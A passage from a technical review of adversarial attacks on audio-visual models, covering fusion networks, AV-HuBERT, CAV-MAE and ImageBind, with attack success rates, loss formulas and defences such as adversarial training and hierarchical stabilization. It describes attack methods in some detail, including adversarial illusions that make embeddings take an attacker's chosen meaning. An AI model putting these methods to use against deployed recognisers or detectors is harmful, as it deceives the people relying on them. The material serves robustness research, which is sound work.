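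Late fusion keeps a complete visual branch that altered audio cannot affect, although it also needs the most parameters. Tian and Xu's results on MIT-MUSIC fit this explanation. Under an FGSM attack on the audio, accuracy was 51.9% when the network concatenated the audio and visual features, 35.6% when it added them, and 28.9% when it used the audio feature to rescale the visual feature. These results suggest that pretrained models such as AV-HuBERT, which mix the streams early, may also be vulnerable.

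### A fusion layer that looks for the odd one out

If a network could tell which stream the attacker had altered, it could leave that stream out. Yang, Lin and colleagues built this idea into the fusion step of networks with three inputs. They first trained an ordinary network on clean data and froze its feature extractors. They then added an *odd-one-out network* $o$, which compares the features $z$ from all $k$ streams and outputs $k+1$ probabilities: one for each stream being the corrupted one, and one for all of them being clean. Alongside it are $k+1$ small fusion networks. Each of the first $k$ omits one stream, and the last uses everything. The layer's output is the weighted sum

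$$z_{\text{out}}=\sum_{i=1}^{k+1} o(z)_i\, e_i(z)$$

where $e_i$ is the fusion network that omits stream $i$. If the odd-one-out network gives the sound a 90% chance of being corrupted, nine tenths of the weight goes to the fusion network that never uses the sound.

Each training step adds the loss on a clean clip to the losses on copies of it with a PGD perturbation in one stream. Yang, Lin and colleagues used adaptive attacks both during training and in the final test.

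The main dataset with sound was EPIC-Kitchens, which has 39,596 clips of kitchen work filmed from the cook's viewpoint. The network receives video frames, the motion between frames and a spectrogram of the sound, and names the action as a verb and a noun. The perturbation budget was 8/256 for frames and motion and 0.8 for the spectrogram. With ordinary fusion, attacking only the sound reduced verb accuracy from 59.0% to 0.1%, although the other two streams were clean. The new layer raised this to 46.5%, compared with 21.3% for the better of two earlier robust fusion methods. A network that never received the sound scored 53.9%, about seven points higher than the network with the new layer.

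Clean accuracy rose by 2.5 points on verbs and by 2.2 on MOSI, a set of spoken film reviews that the network classifies as positive or negative. On KITTI, a driving dataset with a camera and two depth maps but no sound, average precision fell slightly, by 1.6 to 3.0 points. The odd-one-out network recognised only 66.8% of clean EPIC-Kitchens inputs as clean, but accuracy probably held up because two streams are often sufficient.

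The method is harder to apply to a system with only sound and picture, because a disagreement between two streams doesn't show which one is corrupt. Yang, Lin and colleagues tested only networks with three inputs. With two, the detector might still recognise traces that a perturbation leaves in the features, but this is a different ability from identifying the stream that disagrees with the others. Even in EPIC-Kitchens, the motion input comes from the video frames, so an attacker who edited the video file would normally corrupt both picture and motion, leaving the clean sound as the stream that disagrees.

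### Defences that retrain the encoders

*Adversarial training* computes attacks while the network is learning and teaches it to answer correctly despite them. Yang, Lin and colleagues applied it only to the fusion layers. Full adversarial training also changes the encoders, and it takes a lot of compute because every training step includes an attack.

On Kinetics-Sounds, Yang, Wei and colleagues found that full adversarial training raised accuracy under a sound attack from 11.0% to 36.9%. Their own method, which follows from the bound above, first enlarges the smaller margin to make the neglected stream more useful, then adjusts the weights of the streams to raise the bound. Combined with adversarial training, it reached 46.4% under attack and 76.2% on clean clips. But the same network scored 62.6% with no sound, so attacking the sound reduced accuracy more than removing it did.

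Gains were much smaller on AudioSet. Li, Qu and colleagues attacked both streams and found that adversarial training raised mean average precision under attack from 0.182 to 0.199 but lowered it on clean clips from 0.427 to 0.397. Training on blends of two clips with blended labels, which needs less computation, reached 0.234 under attack and 0.424 on clean clips.

Tian and Xu instead trained the sound and picture features to be dissimilar, which they expected to make each stream's features more compact. They also rebuilt each incoming feature from a bank of clean training features to remove the perturbation. Under the MIM attack on the sound, accuracy on Kinetics-Sounds rose from 11.2% to 44.7%, well below the picture-only network's 66.1%. They do not say whether the attacks took the feature bank into account, so the gain may be smaller against attacks that did.

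A rival defence in the same comparison, which pulls features of the same class together, scored much higher under that attack, at 63.0%. But its clean accuracy was 64.5%, below the picture-only network's, so it had apparently become robust to altered sound by hardly using sound. Tian and Xu therefore add clean accuracy to the average accuracy under attack when they rank defences. The same check is worth making for any pretrained model that seems immune to an attack on one stream.

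### Attacks designed for sound and picture together

Most of these experiments borrowed their attacks from work on images. Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Audio-Visual Adversarial Vulnerability from Temporal and Modality Perspectives*, designed two that exploit the structure of video. They began by masking up to 30% of a clip in time. On Kinetics-Sounds, masking the picture cost up to 12.3 points more than masking the same share of the sound, and they conclude that the model relies heavily on vision. That is a result about missing data in one network, and Yang, Wei and colleagues' network leaned the other way. (Reliance on vision inside omni-modal models is a separate question.)

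Their attacks add two terms to the usual loss, and the attacker maximises

$$L_{\text{cls}}-\lambda_1 L_R-\lambda_2 L_M$$

$L_{\text{cls}}$ is the classification loss. $L_R$ measures how much the average feature in each stream varies over time. The *temporal invariance attack* keeps $L_R$ low, which steers the perturbation towards features that persist through the clip, because different networks are more likely to share them. The *modality misalignment attack* lowers $L_M$, the similarity between the sound and picture features. The factors $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ set the weight of each term.

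Zhang and colleagues trained eight fusion networks with different encoders and fusion steps. FGSM perturbations computed on one network succeeded 78.3% of the time against that network and 31.7% on average against the other seven. The paper's two new attacks, when combined, succeeded 95.2% of the time across all eight networks, and 100% of the time against each network when the attacker computed the perturbation on the other seven together. These results show that weaknesses transfer between fusion networks. They cannot serve as a single-stream baseline, because the attacks perturbed both streams and the paper gives no numerical perturbation budget.

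The success of the misalignment attack seems slightly at odds with Tian and Xu's defence, which deliberately makes sound and picture features dissimilar, but the two results can both be right. A final layer trained on dissimilar features can use them, whereas a perturbation that separates the features of an already trained network gives its final layer a combination it has not learned to handle.

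To defend against these attacks, Zhang and colleagues reduced the computation needed for adversarial training. They divide each clip into segments, compute one perturbation from a sample of the frames in each segment, and reuse it for the segment's other frames. Training runs in cycles of increasing difficulty, with more sampled frames, attack steps and masked (switched off) units in the fusion layer. Against the combined attack, the methods that included adversarial training beat the others by 10.9 points. Zhang and colleagues' version beat the next best, Yang, Wei and colleagues' method with adversarial training, by only 2.28 points on average. In a separate test on one network, a fixed masking rate of 20% improved on plain adversarial training by 3.8 points, and varying the rate over time added up to another 1.4.

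The paper also tests perturbations from the fusion networks on VideoLLaMA2, an omni-modal model. When asked which object was making the sound, VideoLLaMA2 answered wrongly on 74 of 100 altered clips, compared with 41 under the best earlier attack. The paper doesn't report how often VideoLLaMA2 answered correctly on the clean clips, so the attack may not have caused all of those errors.

### How much pretraining these networks already have

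Several of these "task-specific" networks contain pretrained parts, so the difference between them and "pretrained" networks is one of degree. Tian and Xu started from a pretrained ResNet18 for the picture but describe no pretraining for the sound encoder. Li, Ma and colleagues took their video encoder from a network pretrained on IG65M, a collection of about 65 million Instagram videos, and kept it frozen. A universal perturbation of the sound still did serious damage.

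Yang, Wei and colleagues come closest to isolating the effect of pretraining. They trained networks with ResNet18 encoders on UCF101, a set of videos of 101 human actions, starting either from scratch or from weights learned on ImageNet, a large labelled image collection. With their robust training method, pretraining raised accuracy on clean clips from 56.4% to 85.1% but lowered accuracy under a PGD attack from 43.1% to 26.2%. This suggests that pretraining does not automatically improve robustness, but the evidence is indirect because all three inputs came from the picture, the attack altered all of them, and the pretraining used labelled images.

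A direct search found no study that attacks both self-supervised audio-visual encoders and task-specific fusion networks under the same budget. Comparing results across papers cannot replace such a study. For example, Hussain and colleagues report success rates of up to 96% for sound attacks on omni-modal models, which are not directly comparable with the accuracies reported for fusion networks.

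The table lists baselines for fusion networks without a special defence. Scores are accuracy in percent, except on AudioSet, where they are mean average precision multiplied by 100. A "per value" bound limits the change to each sample, pixel or spectrogram cell, and a "total" bound limits the square root of the summed squared changes. The Kinetics-Sounds rows use three versions of the dataset, so even they are not directly comparable with each other.

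| Study | Dataset | Attack and budget | Clean | Sound attacked | Picture attacked | Both attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tian and Xu | MIT-MUSIC | MIM, 0.12 per value (0.06 for both) | 88.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.0 |
| Tian and Xu | Kinetics-Sounds, 27 classes | MIM, 0.12 per value (0.06 for both) | 72.4 | 3.9 | 1.6 | 0.3 |
| Tian and Xu | AVE | MIM, 0.06 per value | 70.4 | 15.2 | 10.2 | 0.3 |
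| Yang, Lin and colleagues | EPIC-Kitchens, verbs | PGD, 0.8 (sound) or 8/256 (frames) per value | 59.0 | 0.1 | 0.1 | – |
| Li, Ma and colleagues | AudioSet, late fusion | Universal, 0.3 total | 44 | 27 | – | – |
| Li, Qu and colleagues | AudioSet | PGD, 0.1 total | 42.7 | 31.0 | 33.9 | 18.2 |
| Li, Qu and colleagues | Kinetics-Sounds, 34 classes | PGD, 0.1 total | 86.5 | 85.6 | 6.6 | 5.0 |
| Yang, Wei and colleagues | Kinetics-Sounds, 31 classes | PGD, 1.0 total (0.5 for both) | 64.3 | 11.0 | 61.6 | 26.8 |

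## Testing self-supervised audio-visual encoders

A small, computed change to the picture alone can leave CAV-MAE less accurate than it is with no picture. The evidence for AV-HuBERT is indirect and comes from its training method, its error rates in ordinary noise, and attacks on related speech-only encoders. AV-HuBERT's robustness still matters in practice because developers continue to build on it. For example, *Generalizing Video DeepFake Detection by Self-generated Audio-Visual Pseudo-Fakes* (2026) uses it to extract features for a deepfake detector. AV-HuBERT's weights are public, so a white-box attack is possible.

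### AV-HuBERT's pretraining, step by step

The training videos show people talking but have no transcripts, so the method has to make its own labels. In the first round, it summarises the sound spectrum of each frame as a short list of numbers. It then uses the k-means algorithm to group frames with similar numbers, and each frame's group number becomes its label. These groups correlate with speech sounds, so the labels work like a rough phonetic transcript. After each round of training, the method clusters the model's own audio-visual features instead and trains again on the new labels. Shi and colleagues ran five such rounds.

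Within a round, the method masks some stretches of the sound and, independently, some stretches of the lip video. The model then predicts the labels of the masked frames, and training lowers the loss

$$L=-\sum_{t\in M_a\cup M_v}\log p_t(z_t)$$

Here $M_a$ and $M_v$ are the masked audio and video frames, $z_t$ is the label of frame $t$, and $p_t(z_t)$ is the probability the model assigns to that label. The two masks fall in different places, so the lips are often visible where the sound is missing, and the model can lower its loss by learning which sounds go with which lip movements.

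The first labels come from the sound alone, so the model could easily learn to neglect the picture. Shi and colleagues kept the audio encoder down to a single linear layer partly for this reason. They also used *modality dropout*, which removes one stream for the whole length of a clip. If $a_t$ and $v_t$ are the audio and visual features of a frame, the transformer receives

$$f_t=\begin{cases}[a_t,\,v_t] & \text{with probability } p_m\\ [a_t,\,0] & \text{with probability } (1-p_m)\,p_a\\ [0,\,v_t] & \text{with probability } (1-p_m)(1-p_a)\end{cases}$$

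Shi, Hsu and Mohamed (2022), in *Robust Self-Supervised Audio-Visual Speech Recognition*, added noise to the audio during pretraining. With a probability of one in four, they mixed music, babble, natural sounds or another person's speech into a clip, at the same energy as the speaker's voice. The model still had to predict labels derived from the clean recording.

To build a speech recogniser, a developer then removes the layer that predicts clusters, adds a decoder that outputs text, and trains the model on transcribed video. Shi, Hsu and Mohamed did not use masking or modality dropout at this stage. They froze the encoder at first and later updated all its weights, so it may have lost some of what it learned from modality dropout.

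### What these steps could do against an attack

Modality dropout trains a model to work from the lips alone, which is a different ability from recognising that the sound has been attacked. During training, the missing sound is replaced with zeros, so the model can learn to rely on the lips when it receives zeros and on the sound at all other times. An attacked soundtrack contains ordinary-looking speech features, so it gives the model no cue to switch to the lips.

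(The zeros matter for the stream-removal baseline too. Dropout sets the audio features to zero, and a silent waveform will not generally produce the same input. A tester should therefore run both conditions with AV-HuBERT and report them separately.)

Training on noisy audio with clean labels comes closer to what robustness requires, because the model must produce the right label despite misleading sound. This would become adversarial training if the developer replaced the random noise with a perturbation computed to raise the loss. The substituted lip footage described earlier similarly trains the model to handle misleading video. However, that footage shows different lip movements, while an attacker can leave the visible movements almost unchanged.

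Another option is to check directly whether the streams disagree. *Detecting Adversarial Attacks On Audiovisual Speech Recognition* (2019) investigates whether measuring how well the sound and lips are synchronised can reveal an attack. AV-HuBERT's training links sounds to lip movements, but the finished recogniser has no output that indicates a mismatch.

### CAV-MAE's reconstruction and matching

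CAV-MAE, introduced in *Contrastive Audio-Visual Masked Autoencoder* (Gong, Rouditchenko and colleagues, 2022), handles general video rather than speech. The researchers cut the spectrogram of a ten-second clip into 512 square patches and one video frame into 196. They hid 75% of the patches in each stream and passed the rest through separate audio and visual encoders. A joint layer then processed the audio output alone, the visual output alone, and both together.

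The combined pass feeds a decoder that reconstructs the hidden patches. The two single-stream passes feed a contrastive loss, which trains the model to match each soundtrack with its own frame. The total loss is $L_r+0.01\,L_c$, where $L_r$ measures the reconstruction error and $L_c$ the matching error. (The factor is small because the matching loss has larger gradients.)

The single-stream passes train the joint layer to handle one stream alone, much as modality dropout does. Matching also trains the model to distinguish true audio-visual pairs from false ones, which might in principle help it detect a tampered stream. However, fine-tuning uses real clips whose sound and picture belong together, so the classifier gets little training in handling conflicts between them.

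At test time, CAV-MAE makes a separate prediction for each of ten frames, pairing every frame with the same full spectrogram, and averages the results. This gives attacks on the sound an advantage, because an altered soundtrack enters all ten predictions while an altered frame enters only one. *CAV-MAE Sync* (2025) replaces the single audio representation with a sequence aligned to the frames. This might limit the reach of a short perturbation, but not of one that runs through the whole clip.

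### Error rates in ordinary noise

Pretraining helps a great deal against ordinary noise. The usual measure is the *word error rate*, the number of wrong, missing and extra words divided by the number of words in the correct transcript. Shi, Hsu and Mohamed trained the same large model with and without pretraining and tested it on recorded talks. The table's figures for noisy audio are averages over four kinds of noise and five signal-to-noise ratios, from −10 to 10 dB. All the models were fine-tuned with added noise.

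| Pretraining | Clean sound, 433 hours of labelled video | Noisy sound, 433 hours | Noisy sound, 30 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.5% | 14.8% | 42.9% |
| On clean sound | 1.4% | 6.9% | 9.3% |
| On noisy sound | 1.4% | 5.8% | 7.8% |

Much of this robustness comes from seeing the speaker's lips. A version that received only sound had an error rate of 25.8% in noise, even with noisy pretraining and 433 hours of labeled recordings. Pretraining on noisy audio also helps. For a smaller model fine-tuned on 30 hours of clean recordings, the error rate in noise was 70.9% without pretraining, 28.2% after clean pretraining and 12.5% after noisy pretraining.

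Even so, the best model doesn't always fall back on lip-reading when the sound becomes useless. Its error rate was 34.9% with babble at −10 dB, which has ten times the energy of the speech. Shi and colleagues had earlier fine-tuned AV-HuBERT for lip-reading alone, with the same amount of labelled video, and reached 28.6%. The comparison is rough because the two models were trained separately, but it suggests that loud babble can be worse than no sound. With a single competing voice at −10 dB, the best model's error rate was only 11.4%, probably because the lips show which voice to follow.

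Kim, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Task Corrupted Prediction for Learning Robust Audio-Visual Speech Representation*, corrupted both streams. They further pretrained the noise-trained AV-HuBERT using two copies of the model. The student copy receives corrupted input, such as lips covered by pictures of objects or speech under loud noise. The teacher copy receives the clean version, and its weights are a running average of the student's. The student learns to predict the teacher's features for the clean sound from the corrupted lip video, and those for the clean lip video from the corrupted sound.

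The resulting model, CAV2vec, had an error rate of 5.1% with objects or visual noise over the lips, averaged over the same range of audio noise. AV-HuBERT had a rate of 6.0%, and AV-data2vec, a similar encoder that predicts a teacher's features instead of cluster labels, had a rate of 6.2%. When hands covered the mouth, which did not occur in any of the models' training, the rates were 5.2%, 6.2% and 6.5% respectively. The improvement therefore extended to a type of occlusion absent from training, but neither the objects nor the hands were chosen to exploit a weakness in the model.

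### Why average noise says little about the worst case

A simplified calculation shows how different random and computed noise can be. Let $s$ be the lead of the correct answer over its nearest rival, and let $g$ be the gradient of $s$ with respect to the $n$ audio samples. A small perturbation $\delta$ changes the lead by about $g\cdot\delta$. The attacker picks the direction that reduces it most, while white noise points in a random direction and mostly cancels itself out:

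$$\text{computed: } -\lVert g\rVert_2\lVert\delta\rVert_2 \qquad\quad \text{white noise, typically: } \pm\frac{\lVert g\rVert_2\lVert\delta\rVert_2}{\sqrt{n}}$$

A ten-second clip has 160,000 samples, so $\sqrt n$ is 400. By this estimate, a computed perturbation at 30 dB shifts the lead about 13 times as much as typical white noise at 0 dB, with a thousandth of the energy. Real networks are not linear, and babble does more damage than white noise because it resembles speech. But a model can improve greatly in random noise and still be very sensitive to perturbations in a few directions. An attacker searches for those directions, which a noise test will almost never hit.

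The training objectives differ in the same way. Let $D(x,c)$ be the distance between the model's features for a clean clip $x$ and for the same clip with corruption $c$. Training on sampled noise lowers the average of $D(x,c)$ over the corruptions the developer collected, while adversarial training lowers the maximum of $D(x,\delta)$ over all perturbations $\delta$ within the budget. The average can be low even when the maximum is very high.

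### A direct attack on CAV-MAE's picture

Zhao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Multifaceted Evaluation of Audio-Visual Capability for MLLMs*, attacked only the video input of a fine-tuned CAV-MAE. They tested it on Kinetics50, which has 50 classes of human action, and VGGSound, which has 309 classes of event. The video is usually the more informative stream in Kinetics50, and the sound usually is in VGGSound. Both attacks, FGSM and ten-step PGD, used a budget of ε = 0.01. This is about 2.5/255 if pixel values run from 0 to 1, but the paper doesn't state the scale. The table gives CAV-MAE's accuracy in percent, including its scores with either stream removed and under ordinary corruption.

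| Condition | Kinetics50 | VGGSound |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 82.3 | 65.5 |
| No picture | 46.0 | 51.9 |
| Gaussian noise in the picture | 46.8 | 52.8 |
| Ordinary picture corruptions, average of 15 | 59.9 | 56.0 |
| Picture attacked with FGSM | 43.2 | 39.1 |
| Picture attacked with PGD | 31.4 | 36.3 |
| No sound | 67.0 | 26.4 |
| Ordinary noise in the sound, average of 6 | 69.3 | 25.6 |

Gaussian noise lowered CAV-MAE almost exactly to its score without a picture, as would happen if the model could not use the picture and relied on the sound. PGD lowered it about 15 points further on both datasets, so the altered picture must have overridden correct evidence in the sound on many clips. The single-step attack had the same effect on VGGSound, where it left accuracy nearly 13 points below the score without a picture. Zhao and colleagues did not test random noise at the attack's strength of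 0.01, but the Gaussian noise in their corruption test was presumably much stronger, so noise alone is unlikely to explain the extra drop.

For comparison, *AVROBUSTBENCH* (Maharana, Kushwaha and colleagues, 2025) corrupted sound and picture together, for instance by adding rain to both the frames and the soundtrack. At the highest severity, CAV-MAE's accuracy on VGGSound fell from 65.5% to 35.5%, averaged over 15 kinds of corruption. The small adversarial change to the picture alone lowered accuracy by nearly as much.

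A stronger attack might have lowered these accuracies further, so they are best read as upper limits on CAV-MAE's accuracy under this budget. PGD's step size was 0.5, fifty times the budget, and the update in the paper multiplies it by the raw gradient instead of its sign. The length of each step therefore depends on the size of the gradients, and the paper doesn't mention tuning the step size or restarting the search.

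The experiment doesn't show whether pretraining helped, because it doesn't include the same network trained from scratch. Zhao and colleagues also didn't attack the audio, because their audio processing included steps they couldn't compute gradients through. This is a limit of the software more than of the model, since a tester can rewrite the spectrogram conversion so that gradients pass through it.

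Adding ordinary noise to the sound lowered CAV-MAE's accuracy on VGGSound to 25.6% on average, slightly below its accuracy without sound. Crowd noise lowered it to 16.8%, but a crowd is itself a recognisable event, so the model may sometimes have been classifying the noise instead of the original event. If ordinary noise can override the picture, an adversarial perturbation of the sound probably can too, though perhaps not if it is faint.

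A search of preprints for AV-HuBERT by name found no attacks on it. The search did not cover AV-data2vec by name, so it could have missed attacks on that model. Recent research on audio-visual attacks has mostly used older networks. For example, Zhang and colleagues built all eight of their fusion networks from AlexNet, VGG and ResNet encoders.

### Speech encoders under attack

The nearest evidence for AV-HuBERT comes from encoders trained on unlabelled speech alone. In *Characterizing the Adversarial Vulnerability of Speech Self-Supervised Learning*, Wu, Zheng and colleagues (2021) attacked wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT, the model that AV-HuBERT extends. The attacker knew the encoder's weights but not the task or the classifier built on the encoder. Each attack therefore pushed the encoder's features, averaged over its layers, as far as possible from their clean values. The same perturbation could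 damage any task that used those features.

As a control, Wu and colleagues added Gaussian noise at a noise-to-signal ratio similar to the attack's. When identifying what a speaker wants done, such as turning on a light, wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT both scored 100% on clean clips. Gaussian noise lowered their scores to 93.7% and 99.7%, while the attack lowered them to 55.7% and 69.7%. In speech recognition, the attack raised their word error rates from zero to 19.2% and 26.8%, compared with 0.5% or less for Gaussian noise. Five listeners matched a reference recording to its clean or altered version correctly 58.9% of the time, against 50% for guessing. This suggests the change was faintly audible, although five listeners is a small sample.

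These results understate the danger, because the attacker didn't know the classifier. Mousavi and colleagues gave the attacker full access, with 50 steps and two restarts for each of four attacks at 30 dB. On the same kind of intent task, the undefended HuBERT classified only 4.6% of the clips correctly under all four attacks. The two studies used different budgets and clips, which may explain part of the difference.

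In *Hearing the Unspoken* (2026), a model trained to generate perturbations also raised the word error rate of a HuBERT speech recogniser, from about 2% to between 12.7% and 27.2%, depending on its settings. *Watch What You Pretrain For* (2022) uses a harder attack, which makes such recognisers output a sentence the attacker has chosen. Its perturbations can transfer between encoders.

### Hardening an encoder before its tasks are known

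Developers often freeze a speech encoder and train only a small classifier for each task. The classifier reads a weighted mix of the encoder's layers, and the weights differ from task to task. Mousavi and colleagues start from a simple condition for such a system. If $z(x)$ is the mixed feature and $m(x)$ its distance from the nearest boundary with a wrong answer, the answer cannot change as long as

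$$\lVert z(x+\delta)-z(x)\rVert_2 < m(x)$$

A defender can therefore reduce how far an attack moves the features or increase the distance to the boundary. The method, *hierarchical stabilization*, does both, in separate stages.

The first stage hardens the encoder on 100 hours of unlabelled speech. Let $d_\ell(x,\delta)$ be the distance by which a perturbation moves the output of layer $\ell$, squared and adjusted for that layer's usual scale. Training then minimises, on average over clips,

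$$\max_{\delta}\,\max_{\ell}\, d_\ell(x,\delta)+\lambda\,P(x)$$

where $P(x)$ measures how far the encoder's clean features have drifted from the original ones. (The real objective uses a smooth version of the maximum over layers.) PGD at 30 dB searches for the worst $\delta$ at each step. Every layer has to be stable, because no one knows yet which layers a later task will use.

The term $P(x)$ is essential because the encoder can otherwise become stable by discarding information. Without the term, Wav2Vec2's features moved 93% less under attack, but clean accuracy fell by 20.8 points and robust accuracy rose by only 13.5 points, compared with 43.8 with the term.

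The second stage freezes the hardened encoder and the mix of layers and trains the classifier on clean examples to enlarge $m(x)$. The table gives robust accuracy (%) under all four attacks together, before and after both stages.

| Encoder | Keywords | Intent | Speaker identity | Emotion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wav2Vec2 | 5.5 → 67.4 | 2.7 → 66.7 | 0.5 → 37.7 | 0.8 → 29.6 |
| HuBERT | 5.9 → 69.4 | 4.6 → 72.5 | 0.7 → 41.5 | 0.9 → 32.7 |
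| WavLM | 7.5 → 71.6 | 3.1 → 71.1 | 0.8 → 44.4 | 1.3 → 34.0 |

The average gain was 50.4 points, while clean accuracy fell by 3.2 points. Most of the gain came from the first stage. A version that stabilised only the last layer gained about half as much as the full first stage. The results for emotion are less impressive than they look because there are four emotions, so a classifier that always gave the same answer would score about 25% under any attack if the classes were balanced.

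Full adversarial training for each task is still stronger, averaging 63.0% over the four tasks on Wav2Vec2, compared with 50.4% for the two-stage method. But it took 10.7 GPU hours per task, while the two-stage method took 18.9 GPU hours once and another 0.37 per task, so the two-stage method takes less total time for two or more tasks.

### What carries over to audio-visual encoders

Like HuBERT, AV-HuBERT is trained mainly to predict the cluster labels of masked frames. HuBERT's results show that this task alone doesn't make a model robust to adversarial perturbations. WavLM's pretraining also mixes in other people's speech, a technique that Shi, Hsu and Mohamed describe as similar to the noise augmentation they use in pretraining AV-HuBERT. WavLM did hardly better than HuBERT under attack. The two encoders differ in other ways too, so this isn't a controlled comparison, but it gives no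 sign that training with ordinary noise protects against adversarial attacks.

The value of clean lips is something that speech-only encoders cannot show. For AV-HuBERT, the condition above becomes

$$\lVert z(x_a+\delta,\,x_v)-z(x_a,\,x_v)\rVert_2 < m(x_a,\,x_v)$$

Lip video could help by reducing how far the features shift when the sound changes, or by placing them further from a wrong answer beforehand. It could also do neither, if altered sound changes how the transformer uses the visual features. Measuring both sides of this inequality on AV-HuBERT would show which happens. The accuracies come from tasks with one label per clip, so they can't be converted into word error rates for a recogniser that transcribes whole sentences.

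Hierarchical stabilization looks easy to extend to audio-visual encoders, since its first stage needs no labels. A developer could perturb the sound in unlabelled talking-face videos, leave the picture clean and train the encoder to keep every layer's output stable, then repeat this with the picture perturbed and the sound clean. Mousavi and colleagues tested the method only on sound, so the gains in the table don't show how much it would help with two streams.

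Shi, Hsu and Mohamed have already trained three models suited to a direct test. All three share an architecture and were trained on the same labelled video, but one started from scratch, one was first pretrained with clean audio, and one was first pretrained with noisy audio. A tester could attack the audio of all three over the same range of perturbation budgets, leaving the video unchanged, and compare each result with that model's own clean score. The two pretrained models also need to be tested with the audio replaced by zeros, to show whether an attack misleads them or only has the same effect as removing the audio. The model trained from scratch never received zeros in training, so a fairer baseline for it would be a lip-reading model trained from scratch on the same labelled video.

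## Testing shared-embedding encoders such as ImageBind

Small changes to a single input can reduce the accuracy of ImageBind and similar encoders almost to zero. Unlike CAV-MAE, these encoders process sound and images separately, and researchers have attacked each type of input on its own. The results therefore measure how fragile each encoder is, but not how much a clean second stream would help.

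### Classification by the nearest class centre

Naming a sound by the phrase with the nearest vector, as in the earlier example with ImageBind, is called *zero-shot classification*, because it needs no training for the task. If $\phi(x)$ is the vector of clip $x$ and $c_k$ is the vector for class $k$, known as the *class centre*, the answer is

$$\hat y=\arg\max_k\,\cos\big(\phi(x),c_k\big),\qquad \cos(u,v)=\frac{u\cdot v}{\lVert u\rVert_2\lVert v\rVert_2}$$

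This *cosine similarity* is 1 for two vectors that point the same way and 0 for two at right angles. The class centres stay fixed, so the attacker can change only the clip's vector. For the barking dog to be classified as a siren, the altered clip's vector must have a higher cosine similarity to the siren's centre than to any other centre.

An adversarial input doesn't have to get very close to its target label in the embedding space, because even clean inputs lie far from their correct labels. *Adversarial Illusions in Multi-Modal Embeddings* (Zhang, Jha and colleagues, 2023) reports that in ImageBind, the average cosine similarity was 0.29 between a photograph and its correct label, and 0.11, an angle of about 84 degrees, between a sound clip and its correct label. When ImageBind classifies a clean input correctly, the correct label is often only slightly closer than the others.

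### Accuracy when each input is attacked alone

In *Adversarial Robustness for Unified Multi-Modal Encoders via Efficient Calibration*, Liao, Ren and colleagues (2025) tested ImageBind, LanguageBind and UniBind. UniBind is a similar system that takes its class centres from descriptions written by language models. They used AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks: two versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, one attack that looks for the smallest change that alters the answer, and one that only queries the model. The sounds came from ESC-50, a collection of short recordings in 50 classes such as dogs and sirens, and the videos in the table came from UCF-101. Scores are percentage accuracy on 1,000 clips.

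| Encoder | Input | Clean | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniBind | Sound | 70.6 | 7.7 | 3.2 | 1.5 |
| ImageBind | Sound | 57.1 | 6.9 | 3.0 | 1.2 |
| LanguageBind | Sound | 94.7 | 10.9 | 4.1 | 0.7 |
| UniBind | Video | 74.3 | 20.3 | 16.3 | 12.5 |
| LanguageBind | Video | 71.5 | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

At 8/255, all three encoders scored below the roughly 2% expected from guessing among 50 sounds, so the attack moved the vectors towards wrong answers rather than just erasing the sound. LanguageBind was by far the most accurate on clean sound but the least accurate at the largest budget, so high clean accuracy gave no protection.

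UniBind's video scores look better, but accuracy fell oddly little, from 20.3% to 12.5%, when the perturbation budget quadrupled from 2/255 to 8/255. LanguageBind's accuracy was already near zero at the smallest budget. The search may have failed to find the most damaging perturbations for UniBind's video encoder, in which case a better attack would lower those scores.

The sound budgets are also hard to interpret, because Liao and colleagues don't say whether 8/255 applies to waveform samples or to spectrogram cells. The table therefore can't show whether sound or video is the weaker input.

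In the sound tests the encoder received no picture, and in the video tests it received no sound. With no second stream there was nothing for the model to fall back on, and a stream-removal baseline would have been mere guessing. The fair comparison is therefore with Tian and Xu's single-stream networks, and not with their fusion network, which also had a clean picture. (Even this comparison is rough, because the datasets and budgets differ.)

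### Adversarial illusions

Liao and colleagues' attacks only had to make a classifier wrong. Zhang, Jha and colleagues gave the attacker a more ambitious goal, which was to make a sound or image take on the meaning of any chosen input of another type. They call the result an *adversarial illusion*. For a soundtrack $x_a$ and a target $y$, such as the text "a siren" or a photograph of an ambulance, the attacker uses PGD to minimise

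$$1-\cos\big(\phi_a(x_a+\delta),\,\phi_y(y)\big)$$

where $\phi_a$ and $\phi_y$ are the encoders for sound and for the target's type of input. The formula contains no classifier, captioner or search engine, so one altered input may mislead any system that relies on the vector, as in Wu and colleagues' attack on speech encoders.

The attack was tested on ImageBind and on AudioCLIP, which extends the image-text model CLIP to sound. Each of 100 clips had a randomly chosen target text. The attack succeeded if the model chose the target label in classification, or if the target caption was the closest match to the sound in retrieval. The table gives success rates in percent.

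| Budget per value | ImageBind, classification | ImageBind, retrieval | AudioCLIP, classification | AudioCLIP, retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 13 | 1 | 93 | 90 |
| 0.01 | 67 | 48 | 98 | 95 |
| 0.05 | 100 | 99 | 99 | 99 |

At a perturbation budget of 0.05, ImageBind gave every altered clip the attacker's label, whereas it labeled only 23% of clean clips correctly.

The perturbation budgets for ImageBind and AudioCLIP are not comparable, because the ImageBind attack changed the spectrogram and the AudioCLIP attack changed the waveform. Zhang, Jha and colleagues describe no step that turns the altered spectrogram back into playable sound, so the AudioCLIP attack is better evidence of what an attacker could do with an audio file. If the waveform runs from −1 to 1, the AudioCLIP budget of 0.005 is about 164 on the 16-bit scale, within the range that earlier attacks on speech recognisers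 used.

### Success on tasks unknown to the attacker

Classification and retrieval pick the nearest item from a list. Generating a picture or text from the vector is a harder test, because another network has to decode it. When Zhang, Jha and colleagues fed the vectors of altered images to BindDiffusion, an image generator, 64% of the generated pictures showed the attacker's target, according to a separate classifier. For clean images, only 42% of the generated pictures showed the right object. The researchers also altered thermal images of streets to align with the text "A criminal with a gun", and about two thirds of the descriptions that a language model generated from them mentioned something unsafe.

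Evidence on how altered sounds affect generation is limited to examples. In one, the systems processed a recording of a barking dog as a classical concert once the recording's embedding was close enough to that target. The language model, PandaGPT, had been fine-tuned only on images and text and sometimes described sounds as if they were pictures.

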